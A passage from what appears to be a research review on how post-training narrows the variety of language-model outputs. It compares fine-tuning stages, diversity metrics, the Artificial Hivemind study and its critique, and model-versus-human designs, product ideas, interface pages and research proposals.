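On average, almost all of Think's loss of diversity came during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct also lost a good deal during preference tuning. The losses differed greatly between kinds of task. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

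| Task | Think: fine-tuning | Think: preference tuning | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| General open-ended requests (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Difficult requests from real users (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | −37 | −44 |
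| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |

In the first four rows, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety in both lines of training. Think and Instruct differ largely on tasks like those in the last two rows and on some of the mathematics. Design requests are more like the open-ended tasks, so the results suggest that their repeated answers come mainly from the example answers used in fine-tuning.

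Skobelev and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can increase a model's variety. Instruct's fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of the variety missing from the Think checkpoint it started from. The recovery was small for stories, where the variety score fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.24 in Think after fine-tuning, and Instruct's fine-tuning raised it only to 0.28.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were alike because the model reasons in writing before answering. When they suppressed the reasoning, diversity changed little on most tasks, and they conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. Summaries were an exception. For Reddit posts, the diversity score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, but the summaries became much worse. A model judge preferred them to reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%.

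The models trained with reinforcement learning alone lost little diversity, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. These models wrote stories hardly better than the base model's, and their rewards put little pressure on how they wrote. The loss could be large when a reward applied directly to the task. On grade-school mathematics, Instruct lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's in a single stage of reinforcement learning. The loss also varied with the type of reward, as models rewarded for working code kept 88% of their diversity on average and one rewarded for following instructions kept 99%.

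These findings all describe 7-billion-parameter models from one family, which also includes the OLMo 2 model that Khoriaty and colleagues tested. Karouzos and colleagues say only that the timing of the loss "co-varies" with the data, since they did not retrain any model on a different mix. Apertus would be a useful comparison because its developers applied reinforcement learning before preference tuning (*Represented but misread*, 2026). Repeating the study on Apertus could help separate the effect of a method from its place in the training sequence.

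### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

A model's outputs can also become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model writes 16 programs for a task, and four work while 12 fail in different ways. After training, the model writes 16 programs that all work. The new set will probably look more uniform, even if the model can still produce every working approach it could before.

To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with answers that a program can check. They calculated the diversity score once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. Any loss of diversity that remains among the correct answers is real narrowing, because the model has stopped giving answers that would have been acceptable.

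The share of the loss that remained was 83% on IFEval, the formatting test, and 38% on MBPP, the set of programming problems. It was between 57% and 64% on the mathematics tasks and below 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. The exact shares depend on the calculation. Dividing the average losses in the paper's appendix gives about 95% for Think on IFEval and 65% on MBPP, so the share is still higher on IFEval, but more than half of the loss remains on both.

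The calculation also counts a problem only if at least two of the 16 answers are correct. The base model met that condition on fewer problems than the trained models did, so its score for correct answers is probably based on easier problems than theirs.

Embeddings may miss differences that a programmer would care about, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of the correct programs on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). By this measure, training made correct MBPP programs more alike. The average distance between them was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. Training made little difference on HumanEval, where the base model scored 0.59 and the trained models were close to that.

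The method doesn't apply directly to stories or web pages, which have no answer key. If ten bakery pages become more alike after training, someone first has to decide which of the earlier pages the client could have used.

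## Repeated sampling and the problem of the baseline

Anyone with access to a model can send it the same prompt fifty times and see how much the answers differ, so repeated sampling works on closed commercial models, which tracing studies can't examine. The results are hard to interpret because answers to the same prompt share a subject, which makes some similarity inevitable. A researcher has to know how much similarity to expect before calling the rest a bias.

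### Turning a set of answers into a number

In a typical study, researchers send one prompt many times to one or more models, starting a fresh session each time. They then compare the embeddings of every pair of answers, which means 1,225 pairs for fifty answers. The usual score is the cosine similarity that Karouzos and colleagues used. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ / (√Σ *a*ₖ² × √Σ *b*ₖ²)

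where the sums run over the numbers in each list. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. Averaging over pairs from the same model gives a score for within-model repetition, and averaging over pairs from two different models gives one for between-model similarity.

Average dissimilarity becomes less informative as variety grows. Suppose a large set of answers falls into equally common groups that have nothing in common. The average dissimilarity is 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight, so going from four groups to eight adds only 0.125. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, recommend effective numbers instead, which double when the number of groups doubles.

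If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers of kind *i*, the effective number is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Suppose 80% of a model's bakery pages open with a photograph, 10% with a menu, 5% with a map and 5% with a customer's quotation. The entropy is about 0.71, so the effective number is about 2.0. A model that used two layouts half the time each would also score 2. But with the first model, four bakery owners in five get the same opening, so a study should report the share of the most common answer as well. (The effective number in the earlier example of three bakery concepts was one divided by the chance of a match. That version gives more weight to common answers, and here it would be 1.5.)

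Both versions belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill numbers don't account for how similar the species are. Here the species are categories that someone has to sort the pages into first, and two nearly identical photographic layouts count as completely different if they are put in separate categories.

The Vendi score doesn't require sorting the answers. It takes a table *K* of the similarity between each pair of *n* answers and applies the same entropy formula to the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. These eigenvalues can be treated as shares because none is negative and they add up to one. The score ranges from 1, when the answers are identical, to *n*, when they have nothing in common. Two pages with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and score about 1.4.

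The Vendi score needs no reference set, which Friedman and Dieng count as an advantage. This makes it easy to apply, but it also means the score can't show whether a set is less varied than it should be. The result also depends heavily on the similarity function. If ten answers express ten different ideas, but every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7 because they all respond to the same prompt, the score is about 3.2 rather than 10.

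Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built datasets of 10,000 items and varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were from one another. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Graph entropy did best overall. The ranking may not carry over to studies of repeated answers, which usually have dozens of items per prompt instead of thousands, but it is a reason not to rely on average pairwise distance alone.

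### Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, and chose 100 for close study. They tested more than 70 models, and the main results cover 25. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, with sampling restricted to the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

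For each model and request, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs among the 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the highest values were between models from different companies, such as 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A few of the requests were close to design work. One asked for a description of a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Another asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, and Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus both returned "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both Qwen models are from Alibaba, so the match is little evidence of agreement between companies. The iPhone example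 is better evidence, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such overlaps occur.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, picked out the 50 that were most alike and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models. If each model produced its own distinct kind of answer, they would all have come from one.

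All the requests were in English, and the researchers did not study the quality of the answers. They call the metaphor "time is a river" Western-centric, but they did not compare cultures or languages, so their results are evidence of repetition and not of cultural narrowness.

### How similar are answers with different ideas?

Cosine similarity has no natural scale, so an average of 0.8 can only be judged high against a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole collection, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of these pairs respond to different requests. One answer might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request would be more alike than such a pair, whoever wrote them.

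To find a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Jiang and colleagues gave them the original data, the answers of 43 models, so that they could run this test.

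The researchers separated the ideas in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the embeddings with a clustering program and compared answers from different groups. For each of 15 prompts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers and assigned each to one core idea, without using embeddings. The table shows the results beside the original figures.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Pairs above 0.7 | Pairs above 0.8 |
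|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not given | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different groups (clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 81% | 61% |

Much of the similarity thus comes from answering the same prompt. A pair that passes the 0.8 threshold may well contain two different ideas. But pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity.

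That ratio is less exact than it looks. The 61% comes from a run with a different sampling method, min-p, and a temperature of 2. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a share of pairs, but their main analysis counted requests by their average similarity. They say they used the same setup for min-p. If the 61% also counts requests, the ratio compares two different quantities.

A single threshold is also too crude for 50 prompts. After clustering, the typical similarity between groups ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another. A score of 0.8 would indicate strong repetition on the first prompt but unusual variety on the second.

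The new baseline consists entirely of answers written by models. If models share a style when they write about a given subject, that style makes answers with different ideas more similar, and comparison with the baseline then understates homogeneity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different prompts were hardly more alike when one model wrote both (0.111) than when two models did (0.109). This suggests that a model's general style adds almost nothing to the similarity, but it can't rule out a style that all the models share or one that appears only on a particular subject.

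The clustering could also have raised the baseline by splitting one idea into several groups. For 34 of the 50 prompts, the first program gave unusable groups, and a second one divided the answers into five groups regardless of how many ideas they contained. The median for the other 16 prompts was slightly higher, at 0.74, so the forced division probably didn't cause the result.

The same problem affects other studies that report a level of similarity. Fortier and colleagues put the 100 requests to Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models after each stage of post-training, with the same sampling settings and embedding model. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, which they take as a sign of pronounced convergence. But answers with different ideas often score 0.7, so the level alone doesn't establish pronounced convergence. Comparisons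 between stages are safer, because the prompts stay the same and contribute about as much similarity each time.

The count of eight models in the 50 most similar answers also needs a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. The observed count of eight is closer to complete separation between models than to complete mixing. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent human writers, so it doesn't show whether the models are unusually alike.

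### One dominant metaphor

The best-known figure in Artificial Hivemind shows answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". It plots 50 answers from each of 25 models, with their embeddings reduced to two dimensions. The answers appear as a large cloud around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Artificial Hivemind says that they "form just two primary clusters".

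Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two-dimensional plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so they hid most of the differences between answers. Three clustering methods all found more than two groups for "time", but they disagreed widely on the number. On samples of the original answers matched in size to the new set, two of the methods found one to three groups and the third found 16 to 18. The number of clusters depends too much on the method to settle the dispute.

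Reading the answers is more informative. Claude Fable 5 labelled what each of the 750 new answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. When a second instance of a language model labelled 100 of the answers without seeing the first set of labels, the two agreed every time on whether a river was present.

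The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but most of that variety came from the menus, which only five of the 15 models produced. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number fell to 1.9. Two equally common comparisons would give almost the same number, but here the second most common, the pickpocket, had a share of only 5.2%.

A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers from the 43 original models, and weaving in 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, and the answers were more repetitive than it implied. A user who asked one of these models for a metaphor would nearly always get a river, whereas two equal clusters would have given an even chance of something else.

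Time is an extreme case, however. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other topics, chosen before they collected any data, and had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea in samples of 100 answers. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time, but only 42% of those about travel and 23% of those about nature. If design briefs differ as much as these topics do, one brief can't show how repetitive a model is in general.

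The newer models were no more varied than the old ones on the original paper's measure, with an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across the 12 topics. The two teams thus agree on the measurement but interpret it differently.

### What the original authors now claim

The current text of Artificial Hivemind is more careful than the wording that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise. Jiang and colleagues now describe the comparison with random pairs as "only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline". The caption to the figure showing time metaphors refers to two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional projection, although the phrase "two primary visual clusters" remains in the main text. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple, and that embeddings may miss some of the variation in creative work.

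Jiang and colleagues have also changed their conclusion about remedies. In the version that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Jiang and colleagues wrote that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", because min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety, had left most of the similarity in place. The failure of one sampling method could not show that every remedy short of retraining would fail, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt did make the answers more varied by embedding measures. Jiang and colleagues now call changes at the time of use "an important part of the solution" and training another part.

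The paper's broader claim, that models "fail to generate diverse responses" to open-ended requests, has changed less. The similarity scores don't establish this without a matched baseline, although the labels show it clearly enough for metaphors about time.

### What embeddings miss

Even with a good baseline, cosine similarity may not measure what a reader would call similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well it predicts whether two answers share an idea. When they compared a pair of answers that shared an idea with a pair that didn't, the pair with the shared idea had the higher cosine similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

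In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared embedding similarity scores with human judgments. Three people rated each of 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, and later for similarity of meaning and of form. Both meaning and form affected the overall ratings. The embedding score correlated moderately with the ratings of meaning (0.42) but only weakly with those of form (0.14). A method that matched the answers sentence by sentence correlated better with the ratings of meaning (0.61). One pair had an embedding score of 0.85, but people rated its overall similarity only two out of five.

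This is a serious limitation for design. People's ratings of form depended mostly on features such as lists and headings, which are the textual equivalent of layout. Two bakery pages with the same message but very different layouts could get a high similarity score from a text embedding, although a client would see two different designs. The score could also be too low when pages share a template but contain different text.

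Qiu and colleagues also changed the baseline from a fixed threshold to the distance between repeated answers from one model to the same prompt. They compared this with the distance between answers from different models. Answers to the same prompt share a subject, which affects both distances equally. Across 18 models, the average embedding distance was 0.10 within a model, 0.18 between models and 0.90 for random pairs. Switching models therefore gives a user more variety than asking the same model again, but the gain is small compared with the distance between unrelated answers.

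Models differed more in wording than in meaning, and most of all in their stock openings and closings. To see whether these differences were changing, Qiu and colleagues compared one release a year from five families of open models between 2024 and 2026. On most of the measures that changed, each model became more repetitive, but the models became less like one another. However, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which suggests that they are converging, while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by about 10%. Model sizes and designs also varied from year to year, so the trend has no single clear cause.

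They found a simpler pattern when they followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through post-training. The distance between the two models fell from 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.17 after preference tuning, and hardly changed after that. Preference tuning can evidently make different models more alike, though overlapping training data may have drawn these two together, since the Allen Institute developed both.

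### What a sound baseline needs

None of these comparisons shows whether models are more repetitive than people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that nearly always uses it could be faithfully reproducing human habits, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. People would also give many identical answers to prompts that leave little room for variety, such as completing "as busy as a".

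The most important missing data are therefore human answers to the same prompts. Standard creativity tests provide some evidence. Wenger and Kenett found models' answers to them much more alike than people's, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). But those tests use short, artificial tasks, so their results may not hold for the requests in *Artificial Hivemind*.

Answers written by people are now hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with three prompts and paid online participants, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Researchers who missed this would compare models with models and wrongly conclude that people are just as repetitive. Researchers need to verify who wrote each answer, perhaps by watching participants work or by using texts that predate chatbots.

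The human answers should also match the models' in language, length and instructions, since each of these affects similarity. For studying homogenization, fifty answers from fifty people are more useful than fifty from one person, because they can be used to measure how much variety is lost when fifty users turn to one model instead of working alone. Answers from one person would instead test whether a model repeats itself more than an individual does.

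Researchers need a measure that agrees with human judgments of similarity on the kind of work they are studying, and a separate baseline for each prompt. For the Lagos bakery, they could give the brief to 50 designers who work without a model, mix their pages with 50 from a model, and have other designers sort them all by concept and layout without knowing which were human-made. If 30 of the human pages opened with a large photograph of bread, a model that did the same 30 times would be no more repetitive in that respect than the designers.

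## Model and human designs for the same brief

Human designs for the same brief provide a baseline for how much repetition to expect. They can also show where people and models differ. For example, designers may often choose a layout that the model never uses.

A set of human designs can mislead, though. Careless participants may add variety by misreading the brief. Designers who adapt existing work add variety that came from other people. Participants who secretly use a chatbot make the human set look more like a model's. The procedure matters too, because fifty people who give one idea each can't see one another's answers, while a model that lists fifty ideas in one conversation has the earlier ones in its context.

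### Product and engineering concepts

*Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Generating Diverse Design Solutions* (Ma, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) compared design solutions from OpenAI's GPT-4 with solutions from people. The five design problems were a travel exercise device, a device that spreads powder, a new way to measure time, a milk frother and a towel folder. GPT-4 wrote 800 solutions per problem, in 16 sets of 50 with different sampling settings and prompts. The human baseline was 100 solutions per problem from US crowd workers. The human solutions came from a study published in 2019, so the workers could not have used ChatGPT.

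The team embedded the solutions and measured each set's diversity by the average distance from its centre, the average distance between nearest neighbours, the volume of the smallest convex shape enclosing it, and a determinantal score, which rises as the embeddings point in more varied directions. On average, the human sets were more diverse than GPT-4's on every measure, whatever the prompt. With the least random settings, for example, GPT-4's milk frothers scored 24% below a human set on the determinantal measure.

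GPT-4 produced its most diverse sets of solutions when the prompt asked it to expand each solution with more detail and reasoning. Extra detail may not contain a new idea, so the diversity scores may partly reflect differences in wording.

The researchers also knew little about the crowd workers except that they were adult US citizens. *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models* (2023), the team's earlier study with GPT-3, reports that crowd solutions ranged from very practical to very unrealistic, and that some were off-topic. Unworkable designs, such as a milk frother that could not froth milk, would still make the human set more diverse.

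*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) used a better-documented set of human ideas and also measured quality. The ideas came from 50 MBA students, who were asked in 2021 to propose physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 write 200 more, half from the prompt the students had been given and half from a version that added six successful ideas from earlier classes. College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product, and another panel rated its novelty.

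| Source of ideas | Purchase intent | Novelty | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.4% | 40.6% | 0.221 |
| GPT-4, students' prompt | 46.4% | 36.7% | 0.414 |
| GPT-4, prompt with examples | 49.3% | 36.1% | 0.428 |

GPT-4's ideas were much more similar to one another than the students' ideas were, but people were more willing to buy GPT-4's. GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 ideas with the highest purchase intent. Wording explained little of the difference in similarity. After a language model rewrote all 400 ideas, 80% of the gap remained for the ideas GPT-4 generated from the students' prompt, and 90% for those it generated from the prompt with examples.

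Customers didn't want some of the variety that GPT-4 lacked. Student ideas that were further from the nearest GPT-4 idea tended to have lower purchase intent. But the students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both purchase intent and novelty.

Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed three earlier studies and found that the models' ideas were more alike than people's in every comparison, though the gap varied greatly. When the task was to find new uses for an object, average similarity was 0.19 for GPT-3 and 0.17 for people. When it was to identify problems that a circular-economy business could solve, average similarity was as high as 0.64 for GPT-4, compared with 0.25 for people.

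Later models produced more varied designs for the student brief, though not consistently. Diversity, measured as one minus average similarity, was 0.773 for the students, 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.585 for the original GPT-4. OpenAI's o3-mini, released almost two years after GPT-4, scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. None of the models tested was newer than February 2025.

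These scores probably understate how similar the ideas given to separate users would be. The models wrote their ideas in lists of 100 and could therefore avoid repeating earlier ones. GPT-4o scored 0.679 that way but only 0.452 when each idea came from a fresh session, as it would if 100 people each asked for one.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* matches the human and model procedures more closely. People and simulated participants run on GPT-4o each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view. The paper argues that embeddings exaggerate the diversity gap because people vary their wording more than models do. Two human suggestions to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, while the model's smart kettlebell and smart skipping rope scored 0.71.

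The second example is debatable because both products use sensors, tracking and a companion app, and a designer might well call them one idea applied to two objects. In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) try to settle such cases by separating an idea's core mechanism from its details. This improved agreement with expert judgments by 31% over the best embedding method. *A Cognitive Framework* instead sorts ideas into categories. A gap between people and GPT-4o remained under the matched procedure, and raising the temperature didn't close it.

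### Many people and many models

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested whether people who use different models might still produce varied work as a group. They gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online. Their main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer, so that related models wouldn't inflate the similarity.

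In one test, participants listed unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a book. In another, they wrote a chain of words, each prompted by the one before. In the third, they named ten words as unrelated as possible. Individually, the models were about as original as people, scoring 0.711 on unusual uses compared with 0.696 for people. The table shows the average distance between participants' answers, where a higher number means more variety.

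| Test | Seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

A shared writing style explains part of the gap on unusual uses. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halved the gap. Secret chatbot use by participants would have made the human answers more alike, so it can't explain why they were more varied. Wenger and Kenett also examined answers that people gave in person before chatbots became common and found broadly similar variety.

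On the unusual uses test, answers from five Llama models, all made by Meta, were only slightly more alike than answers from different developers' models. The average distance was 0.441 for the Llama models and 0.445 for models from different developers. Switching to another developer's model would therefore have added little variety on this test.

Terwiesch and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but duplicate ideas barely affect their measure. They pooled 25 product ideas from each of four developers' models, and the pool scored 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' 0.773. The score is an average over all pairs of ideas. If the four models had each contributed the same 25 distinct ideas, only 150 of the pool's 4,950 pairs would be identical, and the score would fall by about 3%. The result shows that the pooled ideas were spread widely, but not that each developer's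 model contributed different ones.

### Finished interfaces

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) compared finished web pages rather than short texts, which leave out most of what a designer does. The researchers all work for Kombai, a company that makes AI tools for interface design, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

The benchmark has 80 tasks, including dashboards, forms, tables and settings pages. Each task comes as two briefs with the same goal and type of page but a different industry, brand and content. One brief asks for a mortgage application page for a fictional brand, Hearthline, and supplies the borrower's name, income and purchase price. The briefs don't specify the page's visual style or organisation. Fifteen models each built a page for every one of the 160 briefs, and human designers worked from the same briefs.

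A program compares two pages by dividing each into sections, such as navigation bars and tables, and matching similar sections, giving more weight to large and prominent ones. Rusia and colleagues trained the program to ignore changes in text, icons and spacing but to respond when elements disappear, move or are regrouped. Structure makes up 90% of the similarity score and colour 10%. The pair's distinctiveness is one minus this score.

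The program agreed reasonably well with people. Three reviewers looked at two pairs of pages at a time and chose the more similar pair. The program matched their pooled verdict in 82.5% of cases, while the reviewers agreed with one another in 85%. But the score can't measure cultural fit, because a page of Agege bread and a page of sourdough would score as nearly identical if they had the same layout.

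Rusia and colleagues report three results for each model. Originality is how distinct the model's pages are, on average, from those that other developers' models built for the same brief. Creative range is how distinct the model's two pages for a pair of briefs are from each other, on average. Appropriateness is the share of a brief's requirements that the model's pages meet, such as showing the correct purchase price.

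| Source of pages | Originality | Creative range | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.603 | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.579 | 0.634 | 95.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 | 96.8% |
| All 15 models | 0.592 | 0.581 | 97.2% |
| Human designers | 0.764 | 0.902 | 98.0% |

All 15 models met more than 90% of the requirements, so incompetence doesn't explain why their pages look alike. Giving one model a brief from a different industry changed the page about as much as giving the same brief to another developer's model. Pages that one model made for two unrelated tasks had an average distinctiveness of 0.811, so the models can build quite different pages when the type of page changes.

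The low creative range is evidence of contextual narrowness, but changing little between contexts may sometimes be right. A bank's settings page and a gym's, for example, could reasonably share a layout. The human designers changed their pages much more and still met 98% of the requirements, but the study did not test whether those larger changes served users better.

### First for originality and last for range

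GPT-6 Astra has the highest originality of the 15 models and the lowest creative range. A model can have both because originality measures how much its designs differ from other models' designs, while creative range measures how much they differ from one another. If one model put every bakery's menu in a narrow column beside a large map, and no other model did, its pages would be highly original, but every bakery would get much the same page.

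OpenAI's two other models on the panel, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, have the next-lowest ranges. The originality score leaves out pairs from the same developer, so any style these three models share doesn't count against them. Across the 15 models, the rankings for range and originality are essentially unrelated.

Originality scores are meaningful only among pages that meet the brief, because a model can also score well by failing to meet it. Rusia and colleagues later added 18 models, 12 of which met less than 90% of the requirements. One of those 12, Seed 1.6 Flash, scored 0.810 for originality, above the human score of 0.764, but met only 73.7% of the requirements.

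### What the human scores measure

The human originality score measures how far human pages are from the models' pages. The study never compares two designers' pages for the same brief, so the score does not show that designers vary more than models. If every designer had used the same template, and no model used it, the human score could still be high.

Creative range compares human pages with each other, and their score of 0.902 shows that they don't all follow one template. But the study didn't measure how much an individual designer repeats from one brief to the next. A human pair may contain two people's work, while both pages in a model's pair come from the same model. The human score is even higher than the 0.811 for one model working on unrelated tasks. Two different models, each working on one of the paired briefs, would be a closer match for two different designers.

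The designers also adapted existing designs from public libraries such as Behance, while the models received only the brief. A designer who picks a new reference for each brief inherits the differences between those references. The models might have produced more varied designs with references of their own, since GPT-5.5's pages became more varied when Triaridis and colleagues gave it a different list of design features for each page. The human set is realistic because designers often work from references, but the gap can't be attributed to the designers alone.

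Rusia and colleagues tried to estimate how often two designers would choose the same structure. For a page that manages staff permissions at a clinic, they listed 51 workable structures and calculated that two independent choices would match about 3% of the time. However, a language model judged how conventional each design decision was, and those judgments determine the result. A real estimate would need at least two designers to work independently on each brief.

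The comparisons among the models avoid these problems, because all 15 worked from the same briefs without references. They are good evidence that the models' pages change little from one industry to another. How much more designers' pages would vary under the same conditions is still unknown.

### Research ideas and the direction of the skew

Similarity scores show how tightly answers cluster, but not which kinds of answer are too common. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) measured which kinds are too common in scientific research proposals. A research proposal resembles a design concept because both must identify a need and a way to meet it.

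The study used 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those works, and each proposed a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini sorted every idea, human or generated, into one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method.

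The effective numbers in the table, which could be at most 7, follow from the entropies that Chen and colleagues report.

| Measure | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Effective number of motivations | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of methods | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

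The motivations behind the models' ideas were thus less varied than those behind the human ideas, and typically of a different kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human mix, but more than a third of its ideas would still have needed a different kind of motivation to match that mix.

Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they reduced each idea to one sentence and compared the main verbs. The comparison covered the human papers and two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the two models' ideas and 2% of the human ones, while "replace" was the main verb in less than 1% of the models' ideas and 9% of the human ones. The models more often combined methods, while people more often changed a specific part of an existing method.

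Reasoning before answering made the skew worse. It raised the share of ideas motivated by connecting separate work from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts also moved their ideas further from the human mix.

The task may have encouraged some of this. The prompt contained a handful of related papers and an instruction to find gaps across them, which favors an answer that connects them. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with differently worded prompts, but the models still had to start from a set of papers. The human researchers had also drawn on failed experiments, colleagues and years of practical knowledge.

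The human ideas had also been through more selection and revision. Each came from a published paper, so researchers had tested it and reviewers had accepted it. A researcher may also start by combining two existing methods and arrive at something more specific by the final paper. Comparing the models' ideas with researchers' early proposals would show how much of the gap comes from this later selection and revision.

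The labeling is a smaller concern. GPT-5.4-mini's labels closely matched those of two of the researchers on 150 papers, although the researchers had used the same papers to refine the categories. The model was also one of the nine compared, but the other eight showed the same skew.

The aim of connecting separate work motivated only about one in eight human papers, but around half or more of the models' ideas. Unless such ideas are much more common elsewhere in the training data, their overall frequency can't explain the models' preference for them, just as frequency couldn't explain the lighthouse stories.

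## Audits of software choices where alternatives can be tested

Software offers the clearest test of whether a familiar choice is also a worse one, because a programmer can run two versions of a program, check that both work and time them. Where that isn't practical, an auditor can sometimes compare the options against a requirement stated in the request, such as very fast responses. These checks don't cover everything that makes a choice suitable, such as how easy the program will be to maintain in five years.

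### Libraries and languages

Most programs rely on libraries, or packages of ready-made code, but people often don't specify one when they ask a model for code. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) recorded which libraries eight models used when the choice was left to them. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B, are now dated. Each model answered 525 Python tasks three times, and the benchmark included a reference solution for every task.

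NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, the reference solution didn't use it. Some of those imports may have been reasonable, because a task can have several good solutions. The prompt also told the models to use an external library, although looser wordings produced similar preferences.

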